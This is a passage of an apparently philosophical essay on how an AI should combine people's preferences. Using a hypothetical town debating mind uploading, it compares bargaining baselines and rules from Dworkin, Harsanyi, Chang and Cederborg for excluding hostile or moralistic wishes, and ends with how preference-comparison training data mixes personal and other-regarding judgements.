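The lottery protects minorities. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg imagines a united majority of 51 per cent who think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent. If the majority is sure to win, the AI hurts them. In ordinary politics this majority wouldn't bother, since persecuting half the country could start a civil war, but a superintelligence could do it easily and without risk. The hypothetical lottery gives the minority a 49 per cent chance of dictating the outcome, so a majority that barely cares would drop the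 idea.

### How wanting to hurt people pays

Cederborg (2023) argues that the same lottery rewards cruelty. He imagines a tiny group of fanatics who think that everyone else is a heretic and that the AI should hurt heretics as much as possible. They sincerely believe heretics deserve this, as many people have believed that heretics deserve hell, and aren't bluffing to get a better deal.

1. If there is no deal, the fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment, since they must assume that their few votes have some chance of deciding the outcome.
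2. The heretics' delegates must make the same assumption, so they treat the maximum punishment as a real danger.
3. The fanatics would swap their small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
4. The heretics would also rather accept the lesser punishment than run the small risk of the maximum.
5. So most delegates on both sides vote for the lesser punishment, and the AI inflicts it on nearly everybody.

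The lesser punishment could be appalling, since its only limit is that a clever AI must be able to think of something far worse. Each delegate has represented its person faithfully, and nobody has broken a rule.

Yudkowsky put numbers on the argument in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Count heaven as 1, hell as −100 and nothing at all as 0. If the other 99 per cent would each choose heaven for everybody, an ordinary person's baseline is

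0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

If the talks fail, an ordinary person can expect an outcome worth about zero to her, so her delegate should accept a deal that gives her nothing. The 1 per cent can demand the whole future in exchange for leaving everyone else alone.

An equally small and stubborn group with a harmless obsession would get far less. Suppose the 1 per cent wanted to spend the entire future building pyramids and didn't care what happened to anyone else. If one of them became dictator, an ordinary person would get nothing, which is much better than hell, so her baseline would be 0.99. Her delegate would refuse any deal that gave her less than that, and the pyramid builders could take only about a hundredth of what she might have had. The group in Yudkowsky's example can take the other 99 hundredths only because it wants to hurt people.

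More generally, let p be the share of people who want hell for others and h be how many times worse hell is than heaven is good. An ordinary person's baseline is (1 − p) − p × h.

| Share who want hell for others | How many times worse hell is than heaven is good | Ordinary person's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | −0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | −9.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | −0.001 |
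| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | −0.000001 |

The third row corresponds to the lesser punishment in Cederborg's story. A delegate with a baseline of −9.01 should agree to an outcome nine times as bad as heaven is good, because failing to agree would be even worse. Cederborg's 2025 post makes the general point with a man called Bill, who thinks everybody else deserves to suffer. The worse the harm Bill wants to do to them, the more he can demand.

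Daniel's attitude is dangerous in this procedure only if it includes punishment. Suppose the town of 100 used the lottery. As dictators, the sixty would ban uploading and the other forty would permit it, so each of the ten who want to upload has a baseline of 0.40 × 8 = 3.2 units. The ten are at a disadvantage, but they would still refuse an outright ban, which is worth 0 to them. Now suppose that one of the sixty would have the AI torment the ten, which is worth −800 units to each of them. Their baseline falls to 3.2 − 0.01 × 800 = −4.8, and they would accept a ban to avoid the risk of torment. The other fifty-nine could then get the ban they wanted because of one cruel resident, though their disapproval alone would not have been enough.

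One possible reply to Cederborg is that true fanatics are rare and so have little chance of being the dictator. The last two rows of the table show when their rarity helps. A one-in-a-million group has as much leverage over everyone else as a one-in-a-hundred group if it wants something ten thousand times as bad. It is unclear whether an AI could invent anything a million times as bad as heaven is good. Humans seem able to suffer more intensely than they can feel pleasure, but minds designed for happiness might not have that imbalance, and for them h could be close to 1.

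Another reply is that nobody who knew all the facts would still want to torture heretics. This is plausible for people whose hatred rests on a false religious belief, but less so for people who enjoy cruelty or who think wrongdoers should suffer whether or not any god says so. Cederborg assumes that some such people would remain, and a procedure designed for eight billion people shouldn't depend on there being none.

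A developer could also limit how much negative value any outcome can have. If hell could never count as worse than −1, the 1 per cent would have little bargaining power. But the cap would misrepresent anyone who really thinks hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and her delegate would take risks that would horrify her.

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism, writing on Arbital that it is more than enough reason not to bargain from a random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot a flaw like this, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to carry out his proposal.

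### When everybody has a veto

An obvious repair is to let the randomly chosen dictator choose only Pareto improvements, which are outcomes that at least one person prefers to a world without a superintelligence and that nobody ranks below it. Fanatics could then no longer choose to torment anybody, because the victims would be worse off than in that world.

Cederborg thinks this repair leaves the delegates with nothing to vote on, because whatever a powerful AI does, somebody will consider it worse than having no such AI. In his most extreme example, two men, Gregg and Jeff, each believe that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and each would rather have no such AI than one that spares them. They belong to different religions, and everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. If the AI spares everybody, both men object. If it punishes Gregg's heretics, it hurts Jeff, and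 if it punishes Jeff's heretics, it hurts Gregg. So no AI would be a Pareto improvement. The result would be the same if Jeff didn't share Gregg's zeal, as long as he was one of Gregg's heretics and minded being punished.

One reply is that Gregg's preference is instrumental, meaning he holds it only for the sake of something else. Heretics already go unpunished in a world without the AI, so an AI that left them alone would make things no worse in that respect. If there were no heretics, Gregg would have nothing against an AI that tortures nobody. His real aim seems to be to see heretics suffer, and it should then be possible to offer him something else in exchange, since people who think their neighbours are damned still trade with them every day.

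In a small example, nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and a machine can make twenty more. The fanatic values each cake he gets at 1 unit and loses 1 unit for each new cake that goes to a heretic. If the machine gives him eleven cakes and each heretic one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 units and each heretic gains 1. Everybody is better off, so a Pareto improvement exists despite his malice.

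But the heretics have to give up a lot to get the fanatic's agreement. He will agree only if he gets at least as many cakes as all the heretics together, so he always gets at least half. If a second fanatic with the same tastes joined him, each would need at least as many cakes as all the heretics together, so the heretics could share at most a third. With ninety-nine fanatics, the heretics could share at most 1 per cent of the cakes, even if there were a million heretics. A veto therefore also rewards malice, provided the malicious person is willing to be bribed.

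Cederborg answers the instrumental reply by arguing that Gregg may not accept any trade. Gregg cares about more than how much heretics suffer. He also thinks that nobody unethical should decide the fate of the world, and he considers an AI that neglects its duty unethical. Heretics also go unpunished in the world without the AI, but no such ruler decides that world's fate. Offering Gregg more cake doesn't make the AI ethical in his eyes, just as later generosity doesn't stop a murderer from being a murderer. Many people feel this way about some outrage and care who holds power for its own sake, and Gregg is unusual only in what he considers an outrage.

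People who would turn down every benefit to themselves and to everyone they love for such a reason must be extremely rare, and some of them would change their minds if they knew more. This is a reasonable point under the random-dictator baseline, where a group's bargaining power shrinks with its size. It is much weaker when everyone has a veto, because one uncompromising person in eight billion can block everything.

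The developer could instead ask whether each proposal improves on a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. Gregg could no longer complain that the AI exists, since it exists either way. But Cederborg points out that a slightly different fanatic could still object. He might think that an AI that never acts isn't ruling anything, but becomes an unethical ruler as soon as it does something other than punish heretics.

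The deadlock doesn't require hostility either. In another of Cederborg's examples, builders in ancient Egypt took apart an old temple and used its stones for a new one, which was later destroyed. One man believes that anyone with enough power has a sacred duty to rebuild the older temple from those stones. Another believes the duty is to rebuild the newer one. Neither wants to harm anybody, and most people would be happy with either temple. But if each man would rather have no powerful AI than one that fails in what he sees as its duty, nothing the AI can do will satisfy them both.

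When economists call a policy a Pareto improvement, they generally assume that people care only about what they get themselves, and don't ask whether someone like Gregg would be upset that heretics were better off. They leave out preferences about other people, usually without saying so. An AI that let anyone veto a policy because of any preference would be applying the Pareto idea without the assumption that makes it useful.

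If no Pareto improvement exists, the AI does nothing. That might be acceptable if the world were doing well without it. It would be a poor result if doing nothing meant that someone else soon built a more dangerous AI with no such restrictions, because that AI would harm nearly everyone the veto was meant to protect.

### Changing the baseline or changing what counts

The choice of baseline, or more broadly of what happens when people disagree, affects all these results. So does the separate choice of which preferences the delegates represent. The table below compares the three procedures with and without the wish to hurt or punish others.

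| What happens if people disagree | Every preference counts | Wishes to hurt or punish others don't count |
|---|---|---|
| The majority wins | 51 per cent can have the rest hurt on a whim | Nobody gets hurt out of spite, but 51 per cent can still take most of the resources |
| A random delegate dictates | 1 per cent can take the whole future | A stubborn 1 per cent can take about 1 per cent |
| Nothing happens without everyone's consent | One uncompromising fanatic can block everything | Two uncompromising temple builders can still block everything |

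Changing the baseline changes who gains from hostility. Under majority rule, a majority can get its way even if it is almost indifferent to its victims. Under the random dictator baseline, power goes to people who want the most terrible things, and under the veto it goes to people who will give up the most to stop others from benefiting. Since none of the three baselines makes hostility harmless, it would be unwise to keep counting every preference about others and rely on finding a better baseline. Cederborg proposes a rule that lets each person influence which preferences about them the AI takes into account.

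The right-hand column also shows that ignoring hostile wishes doesn't fix every fault in a procedure. Cederborg's 2025 post describes one that has little to do with hostility. Suppose an AI adds up everyone's preferences after rescaling them so that each person's scores vary by the same amount, which sounds like a fair way to stop people from exaggerating. The usual measure of variation is the variance, the average squared distance from a person's average score.

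Consider a man who cares about only one of M possible futures and finds all the others equally bad. Before rescaling, he gives that future a score of 1 and every other future 0, so his variance is about 1/M. To bring his variance up to 1, the AI has to multiply his scores by the square root of M. If there are 10^24 possible futures, his favourite gets a score of 10^12, or a trillion. Even if that future made eight billion other people each lose 10 units, his gain would outweigh their total loss of 80 billion.

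Cederborg observes that the man wins regardless of what he wants. He might want to hurt people, but he might equally want one precise life for himself, and in that case a rule against counting hostile wishes would not stop him. The developer would need a better way to compare strengths of preference.

The town's sums also relied on comparing how strong different people's preferences are. The rescaling was meant to justify such comparisons, and its failure is a reason to be careful with conclusions that depend on exact totals.

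The right-hand column leaves out only wishes to hurt or punish, which matters because Yudkowsky's sum depends on kind preferences about other people. An ordinary person can expect 0.99 from the other 99 per cent only because each of them, as dictator, would choose heaven for everybody. If the AI ignored all preferences about others, as a literal reading of Dworkin's rule requires, each dictator would care only about his own share. An ordinary person would then have a one in eight billion chance of getting everything, and otherwise would get whatever the dictator happened to leave. Nobody would gain by being cruel, and the delegates would probably agree to share, since almost anyone would swap so slim a chance for a fair portion. But they would share only out of self-interest, and nobody in the negotiation would be allowed to care about those without a delegate, such as animals and children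 not yet born.

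## Which preferences about others should still count

An AI that ignored every preference about other people would also ignore kind ones, which may be the only protection that simulated minds have. Suppose a researcher wants to run a thousand simulated minds that suffer. If the AI counts only what people want for their own lives, it won't count anyone's objection, and the researcher can go ahead.

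The same rule also counts some hostile preferences. A resident who despises uploaded people might want only that none of them live next door, which sounds like a preference about her own life. Sorting preferences by whose life they concern therefore excludes some that should count and includes some that shouldn't.

### Kindness and the people nobody likes

Dworkin rejected the obvious fix of counting kind wishes and dropping hostile ones, because people aren't equally kind to everybody. Counting affection would favour people like Sarah, whose admirers doubled her weight in the total.

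Dworkin's 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books applies similar reasoning to law schools. He thought it would be unfair for a school to count people's fondness for men they consider virtuous, just as it would be to count their prejudice against professional women. People who are out of favour may be unable or unwilling to form offsetting preferences. Chang describes a case without ill will, in which a white man is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do, because he identifies more readily with white people. If many white people felt this way, counting their sympathies would steer jobs towards white applicants.

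These arguments assume that the AI has already counted the person who benefits. Sarah's own wishes are in the sum, and her admirers' wishes for her add to them. But the wishes of a hen or a simulated mind may not be in the sum. If the AI then leaves out people's kind wishes for such a being, the being's welfare counts for nothing, and avoiding double counting can't justify that.

Counting people's sympathy for hens is still a poor substitute for counting the hens themselves. Suppose sixty people each gain 1 unit from cheaper eggs, and forty people each lose 1 unit because they care about the thousand hens that would be kept in cramped cages. Cheaper eggs win by 60 to 40. If the AI counted the hens directly and each lost only 0.1 units, their total loss of 100 units would be enough to reverse the result. This assumes that someone can compare a hen's units with a person's, which is even harder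 than comparing two people's. Relying on sympathy would also favour pandas over eels, because people tend to care more about pandas.

An AI should count the interests of whoever can suffer, and rely on benevolent preferences only for those it can't count in any other way. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, come close to the first of these positions. They call an AI socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with society's broader goals and takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. Their examples are people, such as workers who lose their jobs and consumers whom a system tricks into buying things. A great deal depends on whether "everybody" also includes hens and simulated minds. Adding up human preferences is a bad way to decide this, because it leaves the decision to those who profit from using them, such as egg producers.

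### Wishes that depend on an attitude to others

Dworkin's example of disguised hostility is a white law student who wants only white classmates. The preference concerns the student's own life, but such preferences often exist only because the person holds racist views or has contempt for black people. Dworkin called them parasitic on external preferences and would not count them, because counting them would hurt black applicants as much as counting the contempt directly.

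The resident who wants no uploaded neighbours may be in the same position. So may the 45 people who disliked living beside the machines, whose 90 units outweighed the ten uploaders. If those 45 dislike the machines only because they despise the people inside, Dworkin's rule removes all 90 units.

Dworkin defined parasitic preferences broadly. He excluded even the wish to have less of a good on condition that others get more, because it depends on a moral view about what others should have. Chang thinks this goes too far. Environmentalists may get satisfaction from recycling because of their moral convictions. An AI that ignored this satisfaction would count only their time and effort, and would try to get them to recycle less. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give the example of an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the money alone but loves to please an audience. Dworkin's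 rule would ignore that pleasure and so imply that she shouldn't sing.

The rule could have worse results than that, which Dworkin surely did not intend. Suppose the ninety residents of the town who refuse uploading do so only because they think the electricity should go to poorer towns. Each would lose 20 units if uploading were compulsory, but an AI that ignored parasitic preferences would count none of that loss. The proposal would then win by 80 units to 0 instead of losing by 1,800 to 80. The rule might even exclude a child's wish to have breakfast with her father, since she wants it only because she loves him.

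Chang would count whatever people want for their own lives, even when they want it for moral reasons. A religious man who doesn't want to come across pornography in the street therefore gives the town a legitimate reason to restrict public displays. This rule would protect the ninety. But as it stands, it also readmits the white student's wish for white classmates and the 45 residents' wish for no uploaded neighbours.

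An AI could count a parasitic preference in full when satisfying it takes nothing from anyone else, and otherwise ignore it. Nobody has to give anything up for the environmentalists to recycle or for the ninety to stay as they are, but the white student can have his way only if black applicants lose their places. Under this rule, the resident could move away, or buy the house next door and leave it empty, but she couldn't have her neighbours evicted.

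### Six rules and six wishes

Several writers have proposed rules that treat kind, hostile and moral wishes differently.

- **Count everything.** Every preference enters the sum at its full strength. Kaplow and Shavell defend a version of this, and would also credit people's "tastes for fairness" like any other taste. Korinek and Balwit want AI to take account of its externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and whom nobody compensates. As worded, this could include disgust.
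- **Dworkin's rule.** Count a person's preference for her own goods and opportunities. Leave out her preferences about what others get, and any preference about her own life that is parasitic on them.
- **Harsanyi's rule.** John Harsanyi, an economist, counted what people want for themselves and for those they care about, and left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He also left out moral preferences, the views people form when they try to be impartial between everybody.
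- **Goodin's rule.** Robert Goodin, a political theorist, would "launder" preferences by refusing to count certain classes of them. The reason for refusing must come from the logic of adding up preferences in the first place.
- **Chang's rule.** Count every preference about one's own life, whatever the reason for it, and leave out preferences about other people's lives. If everybody prefers one outcome to another, all their preferences included, rank that outcome higher anyway.
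- **Cederborg's rule.** If a preference is about Steve, count it only if it is concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The same applies to everyone whose preferences the AI combines.

The table applies the rules to six wishes. The Goodin column assumes that the reason for adding up preferences is that everybody's wants matter equally. Other readings of Goodin would change it.

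| Wish | Count everything | Dworkin | Harsanyi | Goodin | Chang | Cederborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That uploads suffer | In | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| That my father be stopped, because uploading would kill him | In | Out | In | Unclear | Out | In |
| That nobody run suffering simulated minds | In | Out | In, if from sympathy | In | Out | Unclear |
| That no upload live next door | In | Out, if from contempt | Out, if from ill will | Out, if from contempt | In | Out |
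| That a sacrilege end everywhere | In | Out | Out | Unclear | Out | Out, unless meant to save souls |
| That the poor get uploading free | In | Out | In, if from sympathy | In | Out | In |

The five exclusion rules give the same result only for the wish that uploads suffer, which they all exclude. Harsanyi's reason for excluding it is persuasive. Chang quotes him as holding that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. The cruel person remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile feelings are excluded from it.

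Harsanyi's exclusion of cruelty does not cover the wish about sacrilege, because a believer can want the practice stopped without bearing anyone ill will. The wish is excluded only because it is a moral preference. Oddly, excluding moral preferences means that someone's sympathy for the simulated minds counts toward the sum, while someone's impartial judgment that their suffering matters does not. Harsanyi left out such judgments because the sum itself is supposed to be the impartial view, but that reasoning requires the sum to already include the minds' own suffering.

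In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), Harsanyi criticizes an earlier writer, Nelson, for telling people to disregard illegitimate interests without giving a clear formal criterion for them. Harsanyi wasn't satisfied with his own account either. He thought a really satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward, but left it for another occasion. He later adopted Dworkin's position and excluded altruistic preferences as well.

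Excluding the wish about the poor does less harm than it appears from the table. Generous people can still give their own money to the clinic under any of these rules, at least if Chang is right that an AI should respect what people do with their own lives for moral reasons. But their generosity would no longer count as a reason to tax somebody else. To justify the tax, they would have to argue that free uploading is fair or rely on how much the poor want it.

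Chang's clause about unanimity also softens his rule. If even the ten, considering everything they care about, would rather live in a world without uploading, he would let the town have that world. He would also let Ann and Ben trade when they compete for one slot. Exclusion then protects only people who want the protection. The clause does not help the simulated minds, because the researcher who wants to run them can always withhold his agreement.

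### A ban for his own good

Miriam's wish about her father is the hardest case. Suppose he is eighty and wants to upload his mind, which he values at 8 units. Miriam thinks the procedure would kill him, and she values having him stopped at 20 units. She isn't malicious and her concern is for his well-being, so her wish passes both Harsanyi's rule and Cederborg's. If the AI then adds up the values, her wish overrides his by 20 to 8.

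Her father's objection makes no difference under Cederborg's rule, because *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* requires only one of its two conditions to be met. A wish that amounts to concern for Steve counts whether or not Steve approves.

Daniel can use the same opening. If all sixty of the town's condemners want uploading stopped for the ten's own good, their 120 units count again and the ban beats permission by 120 to 80. The ban wins if more than forty of them have this motive. In the Cologne experiment on paternalism, people who restricted a stranger's options said in 65 per cent of cases that it was better for the stranger. If the sixty gave that reason at the same rate, 39 of them would pass the test, and the ten would win by only 80 to 78.

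Cederborg's rule stops the fanatics in his thought experiment, who want heretics to suffer because they think heretics deserve it. It would not stop fanatics who believed that pain would save heretics from hell, and religious persecutors have often claimed to be saving the people they hurt. Such fanatics would at least have less power in a negotiation than cruel ones, since they want only as much pain as it takes to save somebody and can't credibly threaten more.

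One might tighten the rule by requiring both concern for the other person and that person's approval. The father could then refuse his daughter's help, but a delirious man could also refuse to let his friends keep him away from an open window. Some people, such as babies, also can't approve of anything.

A better approach is to judge well-being by the father's own values. Harsanyi allowed interference for a person's own good if that person's preferences remain the final test. He distinguished manifest preferences, shown in what people do, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. If the father wants above all to go on living and uploading would kill him, his true preference is not to upload, and Miriam is right. If he doesn't expect to survive and is happy to leave a copy behind, nobody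 has a reason to stop him, even if she is correct that uploading would kill him. Both cases depend on his values, and the strength of her wish doesn't matter.

But letting an AI act on people's true preferences is dangerous. Nobody is perfectly informed and rational, so an AI that claimed to know what the father would want in that state could override anything he said, and he could not prove it wrong. Chang mentions a useful check from Harsanyi. Correcting someone's preferences is justified if we think he would approve once he knew that he might be mistaken and what he might lose as a result. The AI can usually test this by telling him and seeing whether he approves. It would have a reason to act without asking only if there were no time, as with the open window.

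Telling him may not settle the matter, because scientists and philosophers may never agree on whether an uploaded person survives. If there is no fact about it, knowing all the facts won't reveal a true preference. The father's own view should then decide, since he is the one taking the risk.

Harsanyi had another idea that could help the father. He thought people value being free to choose, and that a moral theory should put a number on this. Suppose one option leads to an outcome worth W\* and another to a worse outcome worth W\*\*, and let V be the value of choosing for oneself. He counted the worse option as equally permissible if

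W\*\* + V ≥ W\*

Harsanyi gave weight to free choice to excuse people from spending every spare minute on good works. An AI could extend this to other people's choices. Suppose the father wants to upload, and the AI judges that staying in his body would be worth 10 to him and uploading 7. It should let him upload as long as he values making the choice himself at 3 or more. This protects him from interference over small mistakes but not over a very large one, because the value he places on choosing is finite.

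Miriam would also lose her father's company, which is a loss in her own life. But she could prevent that loss only by restricting what he does, and people do not usually let relatives veto an emigration or a divorce for that reason.

### Minds that do not exist yet

Cederborg's rule protects the individuals whose preferences the AI combines. He calls this pointing the AI at a set of people, and in his examples they are all existing humans. That may not be enough, because in his "lesser punishment" example the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and then torments them.

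The rule would exclude a fanatic's wish for this punishment, because its purpose is to hurt the heretic. But suppose a man called Victor wants to create minds and torment them for his own amusement. His wish is not about Steve or anyone else in the set, so the rule doesn't exclude it. The rule does exclude Steve's wish that Victor be stopped, because that wish is about Victor, who is in the set, and it neither comes from concern for his well-being nor has his approval. The table marks the wish about simulated minds as unclear because one could also read it as a wish about the minds alone. On that reading it would count, but Victor's wish would still count too.

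The AI could add the new minds to the set as soon as they exist. Steve's concern for them and their own wish not to suffer would then clearly count. But their approval would not protect them, because whoever designs a mind can design it to approve of whatever he does to it. Concern for well-being is a better test for such minds, although someone must then decide what is good for a mind built to want its own mistreatment.

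If an AI counted the preferences of new minds, whoever created the most minds could also end up controlling the future. If one person made 10^15 minds that shared his opinions, they would outnumber the eight billion living people by 125,000 to one. An AI could avoid this by leaving out the new minds' views on how everyone else should live, while still giving no weight to anyone's wish to hurt them.

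### Condemnation as a claim to check

The rules in the table all determine whether a wish gets a weight. But Daniel's claim that uploading kills people is true or false however strongly he feels about it. Brian Barry, a political philosopher whom Chang cites, thought it rather eccentric for someone working out what is good for society to use other people's judgements on that question as inputs to the answer. A utilitarian who does so becomes partly a political pollster, finding out what others believe instead of what is true.

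An AI that combines preferences can easily make this mistake. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) says that social choice theory, the formal study of how groups combine preferences, treats the secret vote as the decisive political act. Its usual aim is the best compromise between private interests that are fixed and opposed. He contrasts it with two views that deny that political behaviour is private. In a public argument, Daniel would have to give his reasons, and other people could answer them.

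An AI could treat his condemnation the same way. It would find out what harm he thinks uploading does, and to whom, then look for evidence. If he was right, it would count the harm to the people affected, but not his feelings about it. If he was wrong, it would explain why. The table applies this to the six wishes.

| Wish | What the AI would check | What it adds if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
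| That uploads suffer | Nothing, since it alleges no harm | Nothing |
| That my father be stopped | Whether he would die, and whether he wants to live | The father's loss |
| That nobody run suffering simulated minds | Whether the minds suffer | Their suffering |
| That no upload live next door | Whether the machines disturb the neighbours | The disturbance |
| That a sacrilege end everywhere | Whether it harms anyone | The harm, if there is any |
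| That the poor get uploading free | Whether they want it and can't afford it | What they would gain |

Kind wishes and hostile ones go through the same procedure, so the AI doesn't need to judge anybody's motives.

The number of people who condemn something also stops mattering, except as evidence. Suppose each of the ten gains 8 units if uploading works and loses 72 if it kills them, and let q be the chance that it kills. If the AI weighs this risk for them, permission is better than a ban when

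(1 − q) × 8 > q × 72

which is true when q is below one in ten. It makes no difference whether six people or six billion believe that uploading kills. Sixty people who had each examined uploaded minds would be good evidence about q, and sixty who had all heard the same sermon would add little to the preacher. Ignoring numbers matters most for the simulated minds, because hardly anyone might care about them at first. (The AI might also think that informed adults may take a one-in-five risk if they like, in which case it should only tell them the odds.)

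Harsanyi thought that when people of goodwill disagree about morals or politics, it is almost always mainly because they expect different consequences. If he was right, most condemnation rests partly on predictions that an AI could check. Condemnation of uploading may be an exception, since concern for purity was the most consistent predictor of disapproval in the surveys, and many people who care about purity may not be predicting any consequences.

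People would learn to make false claims to get their preferences counted. Harsanyi argued that anyone evaluating a moral rule must assume that everybody knows it. If everybody knew that Cederborg's rule admits concern but not contempt, people who felt contempt would say they were concerned, and each false statement would add to the total. If the AI were known to check claims of harm, the same people would allege harms. False allegations would waste time and might do damage where the evidence was poor, but they would add nothing to the total once the AI had checked them.

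### Who does the checking

The AI would often be the best investigator of claims of harm, but it would then be deciding which harms are real in disputes between the people it serves. Korinek and Balwit describe a true altruist who runs an AI for everybody's benefit. If his idea of what society wants is wrong, or if society changes its mind, he becomes a dictator, and they think the danger is significant where no democratic process can correct him. An AI that checks claims of harm also needs to be open to correction. At a minimum, it should publish its reasons, and the people it rules against should be able to appeal to someone else, such as a court.

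The checker also needs a list of what counts as harm, and evidence can't supply one. Korinek and Balwit suggest that where society disagrees, an AI should follow only the rankings on which its members generally or almost unanimously agree. They give saving lives as an example. They also note that larger groups agree on less, so a list of harms for the whole world would be shorter than the town's.

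Agreement of this kind could give people another way to impose their condemnation on others. If 97 of the town's 100 residents wanted uploading banned, a 95 per cent threshold would let them ban it. People should therefore agree on kinds of harm, such as death, pain and fraud, and use evidence to decide whether uploading causes any of them. This safeguard is incomplete, since nearly everyone might one day agree to count "degradation" as a harm.

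The result may depend on who bears the burden of proof. In a 1976 letter to The New York Review of Books, the Canadian lawyer Glen Bell argued that if a policy of unequal treatment only has to be plausible, it will win against equally plausible arguments on the other side. He wanted its defenders to show that it probably works. Dworkin replied that a burden of proof doesn't help much when every available policy treats people unequally, as any way of admitting students does.

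For uploading, it seems reasonable for the burden of proof to depend on who would be harmed by a mistake. If the father is wrong about surviving, he dies, so the burden should fall on whoever wants to stop him. The simulated minds never agreed to take a risk, so if nobody can tell whether they suffer, the researcher who wants to run them should have to give good evidence that they don't. Strict proof would be too much to demand, since nobody can strictly prove that anything doesn't suffer.

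### When the objector alleges no harm

Some people will condemn uploading without making a claim of harm that the AI could check. A believer may say that copying a soul is forbidden and must stop, even though nobody will be worse off for it in this world or the next. If the AI considers only harm, it will give no weight to his wish that others be stopped.

He could try to describe it as a harm to himself, because he has to live in a world where people do this. Chang points out that Dworkin never specified what counts as a "good". If goods include the satisfaction of one's wishes about others, then every external preference is also a personal one and the distinction disappears. Chang thinks Dworkin must have meant something narrower, perhaps a person's own sensory or physical experiences. The same problem arises if harm includes distress about what others do, which is how the 10,000 outsiders'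 condemnation got back into the count.

The legal scholar Edwin Baker, whom Chang also cites, would apply a gentler rule, leaving out preferences about others only when they deny that people have equal worth. The believer might pass this test, since he may think that people who upload are his equals and that God forbids uploading to everyone. But if he passes, so does anyone who wants gay relationships banned for everyone on the same grounds. Larry Alexander, another legal scholar, observes that such a belief needn't imply that anybody is worth less, but he still regards a preference based on it as intrinsically immoral.

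Claims about the soul are harder to judge. A believer who thinks mind uploading damns people is alleging a terrible harm, but the AI can't check the claim. If it multiplied a tiny probability of damnation by an infinite loss, any group with a frightening enough doctrine could forbid anything. The AI could instead let the believer warn people who want to upload, then leave the choice to them.

The AI should count in full the believer's preferences about his own life, including his refusal to upload or to let anyone copy him after his death, even if he has no reason beyond his faith. He can keep trying to persuade people, and if he persuaded the ten, nobody would still want to upload. But he can't stop the ten from uploading while they disagree with him. If most of the sixty are like him, they will lose a vote that they would have won under almost any ordinary procedure, and arguments about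 evidence probably won't console them.

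## Telling the two apart in the data that AI systems learn from

Every exclusion rule requires knowing whether a wish concerns the person's own life or other people's. Much of what chatbots learn about human values comes from people picking the better of two answers, and nobody sorts the picks that way. The same pick could come from personal aversion, condemnation of others, or neither.

### What a comparison leaves out

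Developers first train a language model to predict text, which makes it good at continuing documents. They then train it on people's comparisons of answers, which turns it into an assistant.

Suppose a user asks about uploading, and raters choose between an even-handed reply and one that urges people to refuse. Let a be how much a rater prefers the second reply for her own use, and b how much she prefers that other people get it. If she weighs both, then

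P(she picks the reply that urges refusal) = σ(a + b)

Suppose Ruth wants her own chatbot to back her up and has no preference about what strangers read, so her a is 2 and her b is 0. Daniel cares mostly about what strangers read, so his a is 0.5 and his b is 1.5. Both have a total of 2, so both pick the reply 88 per cent of the time. More comparisons of this kind would estimate the total more precisely but never separate a from b.

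Two questions would separate them, one about a chat that only the rater would see and one about a stranger's chat. Ruth would pick the reply 88 per cent of the time for the private chat and 50 per cent for the stranger's. Daniel would pick it 62 per cent of the time for the private chat and 82 per cent for the stranger's.

One limit of comparisons, according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), is that they don't let raters separate what they want themselves from their view of the public good. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, it asked raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but combined their judgments into a single reward.

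Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that most of the choices raters make between AI answers are preferences in the ordinary sense. Raters usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being harmless, and needn't want the answer for themselves. The paper separates people's preferences about their own welfare from their all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and legal concerns. The choices collected for training may be neither kind of preference.

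Their example is a survey that asks whether people would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Adding up the answers is a reasonable way to estimate people's immediate enjoyment, but not to decide whether the chatbot should generate the stories, because the total leaves out the writers' claims.

With uploading, the opposite mistake is possible. Suppose raters judge whether a reply explaining how to upload is "harmful", and Daniel says it is. A developer who adds up these judgements as though each recorded harm to the rater is treating Daniel's condemnation as a personal aversion like Ruth's.

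Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention other ways to combine such judgements, including choosing raters whom the harm would affect most directly and, where people disagree sharply, giving all the weight to whoever objects most. Choosing the people most affected might help the ten who want to upload. Giving all the weight to the strongest objector would let the person most horrified by what others do decide, unless somebody had first separated personal aversion from condemnation of others.

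### Asking the same people twice

One large data set records more than a single choice. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. They read questions that a user might ask a chatbot on subjects where values matter, and ranked four possible answers to each. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released the data in *CoVal* (January 2026), along with criteria that the participants wrote and rated for judging answers.

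The released data contain 18,384 assessments covering 1,078 questions. In each assessment, one person judged four answers to one question. Participants first flagged any answers they found unacceptable, then ranked the four by their own values and preferences, and ranked them again by what would be best for the world. They also gave written reasons.

OpenAI has not published how often the two rankings differ. Its 2026 post is about the criteria, and its 2025 post compares participants' own preferences with the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. A model that ranked the same answers by applying the Spec agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time.

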